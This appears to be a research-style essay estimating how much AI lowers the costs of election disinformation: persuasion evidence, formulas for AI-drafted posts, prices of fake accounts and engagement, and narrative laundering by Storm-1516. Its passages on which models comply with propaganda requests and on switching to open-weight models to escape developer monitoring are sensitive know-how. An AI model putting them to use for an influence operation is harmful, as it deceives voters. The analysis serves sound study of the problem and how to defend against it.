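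Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. Close to a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have heard the main arguments, so they learn nothing useful from another leaflet. In a primary or a ballot measure, voters have no party label to help them decide.

Repetition doesn't seem to help much either. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

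These results support the sceptics on national elections, but they come from open campaigning, and deception could work differently. If ordinary campaigning fails because voters have already heard everything, an invented scandal has the advantage of being new. But strong partisans may refuse to believe it. The experiments don't show which effect matters more.

### Small groups and small races

A message can also persuade a few people even if its average effect is near zero. Suppose it wins over 5% of a group that makes up 2% of the electorate. The overall effect is 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero even in the pooled experiments but could decide a very close race.

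Working America seems to have found such groups. It ran experiments early in the campaign to see who responded, then sent its canvassers to similar voters. According to a summary by Kalla and Broockman, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than conventional targeting in the presidential race in one state. The evidence for late persuasion is tentative, because it comes partly from non-randomised comparisons, and the method worked only in some elections.

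Sceptics reply that finding the right people is the hard part, and that a model's ability to write well doesn't help identify them. Data about voters is often out of date or incomplete, and Simon and Altay cite experiments in which tailoring a message to more than a few characteristics added little. This is a good reply for national campaigns, but it is less convincing for local ones, where an operator may not need to find a hidden group because most voters have no firm opinion.

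One of Kalla and Broockman's own experiments is tentative evidence of this. In North Carolina, canvassers left leaflets about an officially nonpartisan race for the state supreme court. Support for their candidate rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or very roughly nine percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the leaflets followed a friendly conversation about other candidates, but the effect is far larger than any the same canvassers had on support for a presidential candidate. Attention is still scarce in such races, but a message that gets some can have a much larger effect.

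### Operators with little money

Whether content is the limiting cost depends on who runs the campaign. Project Lakhta spent $12 million a year and could hire as many writers as it wanted. A pressure group that already runs a popular local Facebook page has an audience that trusts it, but perhaps nobody who can produce a video or write in the language half the town speaks. That group is limited by content, which a cheap model can produce.

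Such groups could already make a crude fake for free, and Kapoor and Narayanan would say that crude fakes are good enough for people who agree with the message. A group without an audience would still have to pay to reach one. Local groups are also easier to sue or prosecute than a contractor in Moscow. If *Generative Propaganda* is right about legal and reputational risk, some of the operators who gain most from lower prices are also the easiest to deter. AI therefore probably helps a fairly narrow set of small operators, those with an audience and little to lose, rather than everyone who was priced out.

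### Long conversations

Posts were already cheap to produce before AI, but one-to-one conversations were not. The sceptical argument is weakest where it assumes that everything AI makes cheaper was cheap already. A person has to spend time on a conversation for as long as it lasts, and can't copy and paste it to the next target. At the Internet Research Agency's estimated wages, a million hours of one-to-one conversation would have cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million in pay alone, or up to nearly half of Project Lakhta's annual spending.

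In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set this possibility aside in a footnote, calling chatbots that befriend people and then misinform them "entirely speculative". The possibility is no longer entirely speculative. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, an opinion article for the news site Transformer, Simon accepts that the most advanced models can change people's opinions. He cites a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which chatbots persuaded people mainly by including a lot of information in their arguments, and some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate.

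Simon still expects a limited effect on elections. Participants in the study were paid, and it is unclear how many people would hold such a conversation by choice. Recruiting people is also expensive, as it was in Chen and colleagues' trial.

Simon and Altay also question whether a close relationship with a chatbot would give it much political influence. They point out that romantic partners tend to choose each other for similar politics and rarely convert each other afterwards. But couples who already agree have little to convert each other about, and most people don't enter a relationship to change someone's vote. Simon and Altay add that users know their chatbot is artificial, which may limit its influence. That limit wouldn't apply to someone who believes they are talking to a person, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment it made no difference whether participants had been told they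 were talking to a chatbot or a person.

### Which premises survive

Single false posts, pictures and videos were already cheap to produce, but large numbers of different ones were not, and neither was conversation. Attention and trust seem to be the main limits on manipulation in national elections between familiar parties, at least in rich democracies. There is much less evidence about primaries, local votes and countries with weak news media. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that AI changes little for mass posting in a presidential race, but too early to conclude the same about conversation or these less-studied settings.

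Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters in 2024, it would have left clear traces, such as gaps between the polls and the results. They accept that the evidence doesn't rule out subtler effects. A field experiment could change the sceptics' minds if unpaid people chose to keep talking to a disguised chatbot and their views were still changed months later. A study of a local race could also do so if it linked exposure to votes, using the approach of Eady and colleagues, and found a shift. If large AI-run campaigns in such races again reached mainly people who already agreed, those who fear AI would have good reason to worry less.

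Either kind of evidence requires knowing who saw what, and that information is usually missing. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording of a pro-European candidate planning electoral fraud went viral. The pro-Russian side won, but the recording's effect is still unclear. Existing distrust and pro-Russian feeling could explain both its popularity and the result. Independent researchers have since lost much of their access to platforms' data, so the next such case may be just as hard to judge.

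## How much does AI save on writing the content?

The sceptics accept that AI makes text cheaper. Musser, who estimated the wages of Russian trolls, also calculated how much AI saves on short social media posts, by comparing posts people write themselves with posts a model drafts and people check.

### Musser's formula

When people write everything, the cost of a post is the hourly wage, w, divided by the number of posts a writer produces in an hour, L:

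**cost of a human-written post = w ÷ L**

Musser used wages from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and outputs from 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore costs between about 6 cents (lowest wage, highest output) and $1.91 (highest wage, lowest output). If every value in each range is equally likely, the average is 44 cents.

For a human-machine team, Musser counts prompting the model and light editing as part of the review:

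**cost of a usable post = (w ÷ (a × L) + IC) ÷ p**

Here a is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, IC is the inference cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are good enough to use. The part in brackets is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft. The formula divides this by p because some drafts are unusable. If a quarter are usable, the team needs four drafts on average to get one post.

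The team is cheaper than a human writer when (w ÷ (a × L) + IC) ÷ p is less than w ÷ L. Inference costs so little compared with labour that it can be left out as an approximation. Dividing both sides by w ÷ L then leaves 1 ÷ (a × p) < 1, or:

**a > 1 ÷ p**

A team that needs four drafts for each usable post saves money if reviewing a draft is more than four times as fast as writing a post. The writers' wage doesn't affect this threshold.

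Musser assumed that propagandists can review a draft *a* times as fast as they can write one, with *a* ranging from 2 to 10. This is the weakest input, because nobody had measured it, and Musser relied instead on studies of programmers who used code-writing assistants. In one study, programmers accepted a quarter of the suggestions and became 6% more efficient overall, which implies that *a* is about 4.3.

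With these ranges, a model becomes worth using once about 25% of its drafts are usable, though this threshold is between 12% and 51% in 95% of Musser's 10,000 simulated cases. A highly reliable model cuts the cost of writing by up to about 70%. If 75% of a model's drafts are usable, an operator saves about $3 million on ten million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Few operators post that much. Musser estimated from data Twitter released between 2018 and 2021 that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had passed ten million covert posts on the platform, while Russia had about five million. The data had long gaps, so the true numbers are probably higher. But software had already produced some of the posts, including many Quran quotations in the Saudi and Egyptian campaigns, and a language model would hardly make those cheaper.

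### Review sets the floor

If a human-written post costs an average of 44 cents and reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing one, each review costs 44 ÷ 5 = 8.8 cents. Adding one cent for inference brings the cost of each draft to 9.8 cents. If 75% of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 9.8 ÷ 0.75, or about 13 cents, which is 70% less than a human-written post.

Even if computing becomes free, the reviewer still costs 8.8 cents a draft, so a usable post costs about 12 cents. If the operator pays for computing but posts every draft unread, a post costs one cent.

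| Arrangement | Cost per post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 44 cents | $4.4 million |
| Model drafts, people review | 13 cents | $1.3 million |
| The same with free computing | 12 cents | $1.2 million |
| Model drafts, nobody reviews | 1 cent | $100,000 |

Removing the reviewer therefore saves about nine times as much as making the computing free. But the one-cent figure makes the unreviewed campaign look cheaper than it is, because it counts bad posts as well as good ones.

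Longer texts also cost more to review than to generate. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of generating false or misleading news articles with seven recent models. The average cost per article ranged from 0.13 cents with the cheapest model to 4.34 cents with the most expensive. Three minutes of a reviewer's time per article would cost 27 cents at $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's wage range.

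### A recalculation for 2026

Both the price and the reliability of models have changed since 2023. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word, and Musser assumed 40 tokens for a post. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost $60 per million tokens of output, or 0.24 cents a post. In November 2026 the leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, cost $40 per million, or 0.16 cents a post, according to prices from Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog follows model prices. That is only a third less than GPT-4.

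Prices for cheaper models fell much further. OpenAI's price list puts GPT-6 Luna at 50 cents per million tokens, 1/120 of what GPT-4 cost. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already cut the price of an earlier version of Luna by about 80% in July, while inexpensive Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American companies.

The price per token can understate the cost of a post, though, because many current models reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. A thousand tokens of reasoning would raise the cost of a post to about 4 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is above the top of Musser's range for inference costs. With Luna, the post would still cost only about 0.05 cents. An operator has little reason to buy the most capable model for a two-line comment, so a tenth of a cent is a cautious estimate for 2026.

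Reliability depends partly on whether a model complies with the request. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. It counted a response as compliant if it kept the claim or made it more harmful. Another model classified the responses and agreed with human judges 92% of the time. In July 2026, compliance ranged from 9% to 91%.

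The table below is a recalculation, not Musser's own result. It keeps Musser's assumptions that a human-written post costs 44 cents and that a person can review a post five times as fast as they can write one. It sets the cost of inference at a tenth of a cent and uses each model's compliance rate as p.

| Model | Share of requests it fulfilled | Cost per usable post | Compared with 44 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
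| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 89 cents | Twice as expensive |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 18 cents | 59% cheaper |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 78% | 11 cents | 74% cheaper |
| Ministral 14B (open-weight) | 91% | 10 cents | 78% cheaper |

The biggest change since 2023 is therefore the gap between models rather than the fall in price. A post would cost about 9 cents even if the model never refused and never wrote a bad draft, and nearly all of that would go to paying the reviewer.

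Compliance is only a rough stand-in for p. The Ministral models added made-up details to more than 60% of their responses, which would help some operators and embarrass others. The formula also assumes that every refusal gets a full review, although a person can discard one at a glance, so the figure for Claude is too high. Quelle and colleagues tested only English, and they suspect that models comply more often in other languages.

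Older evidence suggests that AI writes disinformation well enough to pass as human work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) tested whether 2,340 people in Britain could tell AI-written election disinformation from human-written examples. Participants took texts by Llama 3, an open-weight model, for human work 62% of the time, the highest rate among the 13 models. Only three models refused more than a tenth of the requests in any part of the study. Refusals therefore seem to have become much more common at some companies since then, although the two studies used different requests.

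Reviewers may also be faster than Musser assumed. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six German speakers to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The paid hours work out to roughly 300 judgements an hour, compared with 250 drafts an hour for the fastest reviewer in Musser's ranges. At that pace and $5.47 an hour, a usable post would cost between 2 and 3 cents if 75% of the drafts were usable. But these workers only answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment. They didn't have to prompt a model, edit its drafts or keep an invented person's life story consistent, so 2 to 3 cents is a best case for the operator.

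### Can an operator do without the reviewer?

Some operators already seem to use AI to write their content. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites linked to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that invented stories of luxury purchases by Zelenskyy. They found traces of instructions to an AI model or other stray output in 238 articles (9%), across 50 of the sites. One article contained a checklist of ten instructions, including to condemn President Emmanuel Macron and to write positively about Vladimir Putin.

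Anyone who read that article before publishing it would surely have removed the list. Stray English was the only trace in 42 of the 238. That is weaker evidence, but the rate is still about 7% without those 42. The operators apparently either accepted these mistakes or never noticed them.

Musser's formula can't show whether skipping the review was sensible, because it counts the money wasted on a bad draft but not the damage done if that draft is published. As a rough calculation, skipping the review saves about 12 cents a post, or $12 on a hundred posts. If nine of those hundred go out with visible faults, as these articles did, skipping it saves money overall as long as each fault costs the operator less than about $1.30. A fault on a throwaway website may well cost less than that, but a single fault on an account that someone has spent months building up as a believable local person could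 waste all that work.

A second model could also do some of the checking. GPT-5.2 judged the TikTok comments for about 0.1 cents each, while human judgements cost 8.3 cents each. It could label far more comments for the same money, so software trained on its labels spotted hostility better than software trained on the human ones. The quality of its judgements depended on the question. GPT-5.2 classed 22% of the comments as anti-immigrant when asked two specific questions, but 30% when asked a single general one. Deciding whether a post sounds like a real resident of a particular town is probably harder than answering either version of the question.

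*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) goes further and concludes that fully automated production is already feasible, even with small models on ordinary hardware. In its tests, AI personas expressed themselves with unusual consistency across contexts. This helps an operator who wants a believable character, but the paper suggests that investigators could also use it to recognise automated accounts.

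### What monitoring by developers costs an operator

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Musser assumed that an operator who loses an account opens another, which takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. At the average wage, each detection costs the operator $6.84.

If λ is the chance that the company detects any one draft, monitoring adds $6.84 × λ ÷ p to the cost of a usable post. Adding this to the 13 cents in the worked example gives:

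| Chance of detection per draft | Added cost per usable post | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 cent | 14 cents |
| 1% | 9 cents | 22 cents |
| 3.4% | 31 cents | 44 cents |
| 10% | 91 cents | $1.04 |

At detection rates below 0.1%, monitoring makes hardly any difference. At 1%, an operator who reviews 75 drafts an hour loses an account about every 80 minutes and needs 75 minutes on average to replace it, but the team is still cheaper than human writers. At 3.4%, the cost advantage is gone. In Musser's simulation it disappears at 4%, with a 95% range from 0.9% to 12%, so a detection rate of 10% would remove the incentive in nearly every case. In a summary for CSET, the Georgetown centre that helped to organise the 2023 forecast, Musser says that such a rate would be extremely hard to achieve.

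These figures include only lost working time. A company may also publish what it found or pass it to the social media platforms. The operator could then lose the whole network, which would usually be a much bigger loss than $6.84.

### How open-weight models cap the deterrent

An operator who finds monitoring too expensive can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. A company's monitoring can therefore never cost the operator more than the difference between its own model and the best open alternative. In Musser's terms, the operator stays with the monitored model only while

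**P × λ < (w ÷ (a × L) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ p₂**

where P is the cost of a detection, p₁ is the usable share of drafts from the monitored model and p₂ is the share from the open one.

Suppose 75% of the monitored model's drafts are usable and the open model does 90% as well, so 67.5% of its drafts are usable. A usable post then costs 13.1 cents with the monitored model, before counting any detections, and 14.5 cents with the open one. The operator will switch to the open model once the chance of detection passes about 0.16% per draft. If there were no open model, the operator would keep using the monitored one until that chance reached 3.4%, then return to human writers. Over ten million posts, monitoring can add at most about $145,000 to the operator's costs, compared with about $3 million if there were no open model.

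Musser estimates under $250,000 for an open model that does 90% as well. A later passage gives $740,000 for a case where 75% of one model's drafts and 70% of the other's are usable, but this seems to be a mistake, since the paper's formula gives only about $100,000.

All these cases assume that the monitored model is better at the job, but for propaganda in 2026 the open model may be better. In Quelle and colleagues' test, the open Ministral and Gemma models fulfilled 78% to 91% of the requests, compared with 45% to 54% for the GPT-5.6 models and 9% to 13% for Claude. If p₂ is larger than p₁, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, and a cost-conscious operator chooses the open model even if nobody monitors the other one. Refusals then do more than monitoring to keep operators off a company's model, but most of those operators switch to another model.

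The French articles are consistent with this. Icard and colleagues had several models rewrite them, on the principle that a model changes text from its own family less than other text. The results pointed to Meta's Llama 3 and perhaps also to models from the French company Mistral. Both companies publish open-weight models. The evidence is indirect, but it supports security researchers at Insikt Group, who had earlier attributed the articles to Llama 3.

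Open models also trail closed models by less in general ability than they did in 2023. In October 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index of model ability that Willison cites, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Its developer, Moonshot, promised to release the full weights by November 4.

An open model does have fixed costs. Musser assumed that an operator could adapt one for $600 and compared it with an equally good model whose monitoring detects 0.1% of drafts. The open model becomes cheaper after roughly 130,000 posts, so the operator of a small campaign might still prefer the monitored one. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts. King and colleagues estimate that China's government commenters together write close to that many a year, but the work is split among hundreds of separate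 offices, and none would recover the cost alone.

Operators don't always choose the cheapest option. Musser points out that some Twitter accounts in 2023 were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, so their owners had evidently picked the familiar product over a cheaper open model. Such operators may give up after a few refusals or a closed account, so monitoring deters them more than the formula implies.

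### What the calculation leaves out

Musser's dollar figures come almost entirely from Russian wages. The percentages should carry over to other countries better, since higher pay raises the cost of writing posts, reviewing them and replacing accounts in the same proportion. At $20 an hour and 15 posts an hour, a human-written post costs $1.33. Using a model would cut that to about 37 cents, given the same reviewing speed and reliability as in the worked example. Where nobody pays for the writing separately, as seems to be true of China's government commenters, a model saves working time but no money.

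The formula also applies only to short texts, and a model that is reliable for comments may be much less reliable for long articles. It assumes that every post costs the same, but human writers cost less per post when they copy and paste. Musser argues that the quotas behind the estimates already allow for this. The formula also leaves out any benefit from better writing.

The most important omission is the cost of everything besides the text. Musser notes that keeping a large network of accounts running often costs more than producing its content. In the hypothetical $100,000 campaign that spends $20,000 on content, a 70% saving on writing, after paying reviewers, lowers the total to $86,000 and the cost per changed mind from $100 to $86. Without reviewers, the cost per changed mind falls to just over $80, if the unreviewed posts persuade as many people.

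## What does it cost to get the message seen?

An operator needs an account that the platform doesn't remove before the post is published. The account also needs followers, or the operator has to pay for promotion. The platform's ranking system, the software that selects which posts each user sees, then has to select the post over others published that day. Operators buy fake likes and comments partly to try to influence that selection.

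### The price of an account

Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive these codes, and some run thousands of SIM cards at once. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in Science, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of one verification daily across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

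The prices vary enormously by country. These are the averages for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*:

| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The worldwide average price was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok. WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram ($0.89) cost far more. Both apps show other users the account's phone number, so an operator who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

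Purchased verifications sometimes fail. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a vendor charges for failures, a verification priced at 26 cents costs an average of $1.24 per success at the lower rate and 29 cents at the higher one.

Ready-made accounts can be even cheaper. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found average prices of 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account, 1.3 for X, 8.6 for Facebook and 71.5 for the Russian network VKontakte. These prices cover a login but no audience, and some are below the Cambridge averages, probably because a seller can verify accounts wherever phone numbers are cheapest.

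### The price of looking popular

The NATO centre has tested the market for fake engagement since 2019. In the latest round, from September to November 2025, its researchers published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and bought reactions to them from ten commercial providers. For €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction, they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from about 30,000 fake accounts.

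They also placed advertisements through fake accounts. For €130, the platforms showed the advertisements 206,234 times, and the advertisements received 200 likes. The researchers had not bought those likes, so they probably came from real people. If so, each cost 65 cents, about 250 times as much as a bought interaction. The comparison is rough, since most of the money went on views, but it shows that fake engagement is much cheaper than real engagement. They spent another €121 on 17,442 fake comments on the advertisements.

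Polish media reported these sums as the price of a disinformation campaign. In June 2026, Press.pl's *Kampanię dezinformacyjną można kupić już za tysiąc złotych. Raport NATO* used the NATO report to put the price at just over 1,000 złoty. In November, Interia Biznes' *Za 2 tys. zł można kupić tysiące botów* ("For 2,000 złoty you can buy thousands of bots") cited the same report and put it at 2,000 złoty.

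Both figures are compatible with the original. The €252 is a little over 1,000 złoty, and adding the two advertising payments brings the total to €503, or about 2,100 złoty, so the higher figure is probably the sum of the two tests. The NATO report is confusing on this point because its summary gives €252 as the cost of the advertising results, while its main text gives it as the cost of the ordinary engagement.

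"Thousands of bots" is also fair. At 8.6 cents each, 2,000 złoty would buy about 5,500 bare Facebook accounts. But "campaign" is an exaggeration, because the test had no political message or target audience. It measured whether the fake reactions arrived and stayed online, but not whether they led a ranking system to show the posts to more real people. If they didn't, the buyer paid only for a higher reaction count.

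### How much of it survives

Platforms removed more fake accounts and engagement in 2025 than in any earlier round. The researchers checked the accounts five weeks after purchase and the engagement after four.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Fake engagement still online, 2024 | Fake engagement still online, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
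| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | – | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 100% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average, platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. That average counts every platform equally, and it would be 43% without VKontakte, which deleted nearly all of the fake accounts. However, VKontakte left most of those accounts' likes and comments in place.

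When platforms remove bought engagement, the buyer in effect pays more for each interaction that survives. If 43% is left on X, each surviving interaction costs about 2.3 times the original price. On Instagram the multiple is only 1.2. Even if platforms removed nine in ten interactions, the price of each survivor would rise from a quarter of a cent to only two and a half cents.

Speed may matter more than the final count, because most posts stop attracting readers within days. Providers delivered about 96% of the engagement within 72 hours in 2024 and about 76.5% in 2025. Likes that arrive after readers have moved on have little effect, as do removals that come three weeks late.

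### Which of these costs AI lowers

The largest cost of a fake account used to be the person who ran it. The Internet Research Agency's Twitter quotas came to about 150 posts a month for each account. At 44 cents for a human-written post, each account cost about $66 a month to keep active. An open-weight model whose drafts a person reviews, at about 10 cents a post, would lower that to $15, and a model without a reviewer would lower it to about 15 cents. These figures cover only the writing. The first two are far larger than the one-off price of a phone number, while the last is smaller than the price of an American number.

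AI can also create a fake persona and keep it posting. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used AI models to produce the text and pictures for an invented character. After the initial set-up, software published the character's posts on every platform in the test without human help. The team found that €10 would pay for thousands of images or hundreds of short videos.

Convincing activity can even replace some of the followers. The NATO report includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, of posts about Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025. Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake, many of them with AI-made pictures and plausible local names. It found that newer fake accounts increasingly comment under the posts of journalists and influencers, where real readers already are, instead of posting to each other. A model can write a comment that fits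 each discussion, which copied-and-pasted text could never do. Cyabra has a commercial interest in presenting such accounts as a serious threat, and its analysis does not show whether they influenced anyone.

AI does not make SIM cards cheaper, and it cannot stop a platform from closing an account, although believable behaviour may delay the closure. It also cannot produce real followers on demand, so operators who want an established audience usually have to pay someone who already has one. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) cites a CNN report about a pro-Trump influencer who said that a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. That is about 40,000 times the price of a bought interaction, and the people running the Russian campaign Storm-1516 evidently thought such posts were worth buying.

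### When the aim is attention

Storm-1516, the campaign that invented luxury purchases by President Zelenskyy and his wife, relies on paid influencers more than on fake accounts. Viginum, a French government unit that investigates foreign interference, traced 77 of the campaign's stories and found no widespread use of bot networks to promote them. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), an earlier Clemson report, noted that the campaign did not invest heavily in fake personas and cost less than its Soviet predecessors.

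The researchers call the technique narrative laundering. Operators place an invented story somewhere obscure, pass it through sources that look more and more respectable, and hope real people will repeat it without knowing where it came from.

Warren and colleagues measured how well this worked for 11 stories released between July 2023 and December 2024. They compared Google searches and posts on X in the weeks after each release with those in the four weeks before it. They also had a language model classify 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy to see whether the stories increased talk of corruption or merely replaced other accusations.

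| Average share | Four weeks before | Week of release | Following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| X posts about Zelenskyy with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | 7.6% | About 1% |
| X posts about Zelenskyy that suggest corruption | 10.2% | 17% | No clear difference from before |
| Zelenskyy-related Google searches about the story | 0.1% | About 5.4% | About 2.6% |

About 75,000 posts a day on X mentioned Zelenskyy or his wife, so 7.6% of an average week's posts is roughly 40,000. Some individual stories reached 20% of the conversation.

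The keyword result is the strongest because the keywords were so rare beforehand. When the researchers left out accounts with very few followers, which are more likely to be bots, the effect was similar or larger. The rise in Google searches also suggests real people were curious, though its size is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.6 to 10 percentage points. A search doesn't mean someone believed the story, since people also search to check a claim.

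The corruption result needs more caution. The language model found only 58% of the posts that human coders had marked as suggesting corruption. The operators may also have released stories when Zelenskyy's finances or Western aid were already in the news, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway.

Each story faded quickly. Across all 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised the share of posts suggesting corruption by about one percentage point, from a base of 10.2%. Warren and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 10%, which is relative to that base. They estimate that the whole campaign, which released about one story a week, could have influenced 7% to 10% of the conversation on its chosen topics. That assumes the other stories did as well as these 11. They may not have, since a story about a presidential yacht is easier to remember than most political claims.

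These results are compatible with Eady and colleagues' finding that exposure to Russian posts in 2016 had no measurable effect on votes. Warren and colleagues argue that if a story spreads because others retell it in their own words, it also reaches people who never received the original posts, so a study of exposure to those posts would miss any effect of the retellings. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any beliefs changed.

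A campaign may not need to change people's views if politicians mistake the discussion for public opinion. Research on Twitter cited by Warren and colleagues found that legislators are more likely to follow the public's choice of topics than to set it, and that they respond especially to their own supporters. While attacking aid to Ukraine, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to one of the campaign's stories, about Zelenskyy buying yachts, and JD Vance repeated another, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Both were already critics of that aid, so neither case shows that a story changed policy.

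Attention can be cheap when real people supply most of the posts. Nobody outside the campaign knows how many influencers it paid for each story, but if it paid 50 of them $100 each, $5,000 would have produced about 40,000 posts, or 12.5 cents a post. An AI-drafted post that a person has reviewed costs about the same, but most of the campaign's posts would come from real people with real followers. The effect lasts a week or two, so the operator needs a steady supply of new stories. AI makes the stories cheaper to produce, but the operator still has to pay influencers to spread each one.

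### Raising the price

The Cambridge figures suggest that governments can make fake accounts much more expensive. A verification costs 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States, and the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. The comparison between countries is observational, though, and an operator who wants to influence Japanese users on Instagram can register the accounts elsewhere. Local rules should matter most on WhatsApp and Telegram, where the number's country is visible.

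In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account with a local phone number rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They suspect that influence operations were buying local numbers, although other customers may also want more accounts at election time.

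An identity rule would also hurt an automated operation much more than a troll farm. The table below uses the writing costs given earlier and assumes that each account lasts a month and publishes 150 posts.

| Who writes the posts | Monthly cost with an American number | With a Japanese number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $66.26 | $70.93 | 7% more |
| A model, with human review | $15.26 | $19.93 | 31% more |
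| A model alone | $0.41 | $5.08 | 12 times as much |

AI therefore makes account verification a more useful defence than it was against human trolls, but still a modest one, since a thousand accounts at the Japanese price would cost only about $5,000 a month.

The clearest case of a law changing the market is Russia's ban on registering accounts for other people. By September 2025, vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but they still sold numbers from other countries, and some of these vendors operated from Russia. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the index should eventually show whether British prices rise.

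The evidence is mixed on whether platform enforcement makes fake engagement more expensive. X removed most of the fake engagement in the NATO test and became the most expensive platform for a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers. Facebook also removed more than the year before, but its prices fell. Accounts on X cost only 1.3 cents each even though X closed 82% of them, so sellers apparently replace them easily. In Jackson and Hendrix's interview, the Clemson researchers discussed X's removal of a network of 200,000 accounts. Buying that many new accounts would cost €2,600, so the serious loss would be any followers and history the old ones had built up.

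User reports are less effective than the platforms' own detection. In 2019, NATO StratCom COE reported fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% were still active three weeks later, according to its *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*. In 2025, no platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts reported to it. TikTok removed the fake activity on the posts the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on the other posts.

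Stricter control of advertising might do more, because advertisements put a message in front of real people. The NATO researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and these cost more than ordinary accounts. They left VKontakte out of that test because it requires a complicated government identity check. Such a check deters buyers, but in Russia it also lets the state identify advertisers. In Britain, the Integrity Institute's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity* examined how platforms verify advertisers, and its findings informed a draft code of practice from the regulator, Ofcom.

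None of this stops an operator from paying an influencer. Governments can punish the people involved, and in December 2025 the European Union sanctioned a man it accused of taking part in pro-Kremlin influence operations. NewsGuard reported that he denies any links to the Russian government. Nine months later Storm-1516 was still active, this time against the Baltic states, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026).

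It is also getting harder to tell whether a countermeasure has worked. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (October 2026) examined the claim that Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russian bots. She found that the evidence didn't establish this, and that researchers' shrinking access to platform data made such claims harder to check.

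## Does AI change more minds per dollar than people do?

Once an operator has reached someone, the cost per changed mind depends on how persuasive the message is. In the largest tests of 2026, chatbots were more persuasive than paid human experts or campaign adverts. But drawing someone into a conversation costs far more than showing them an advert, so chatbots can still cost more than adverts per changed mind.

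### How far one conversation moves opinion

The British study that Simon cites, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people whom no chatbot had tried to persuade. Participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

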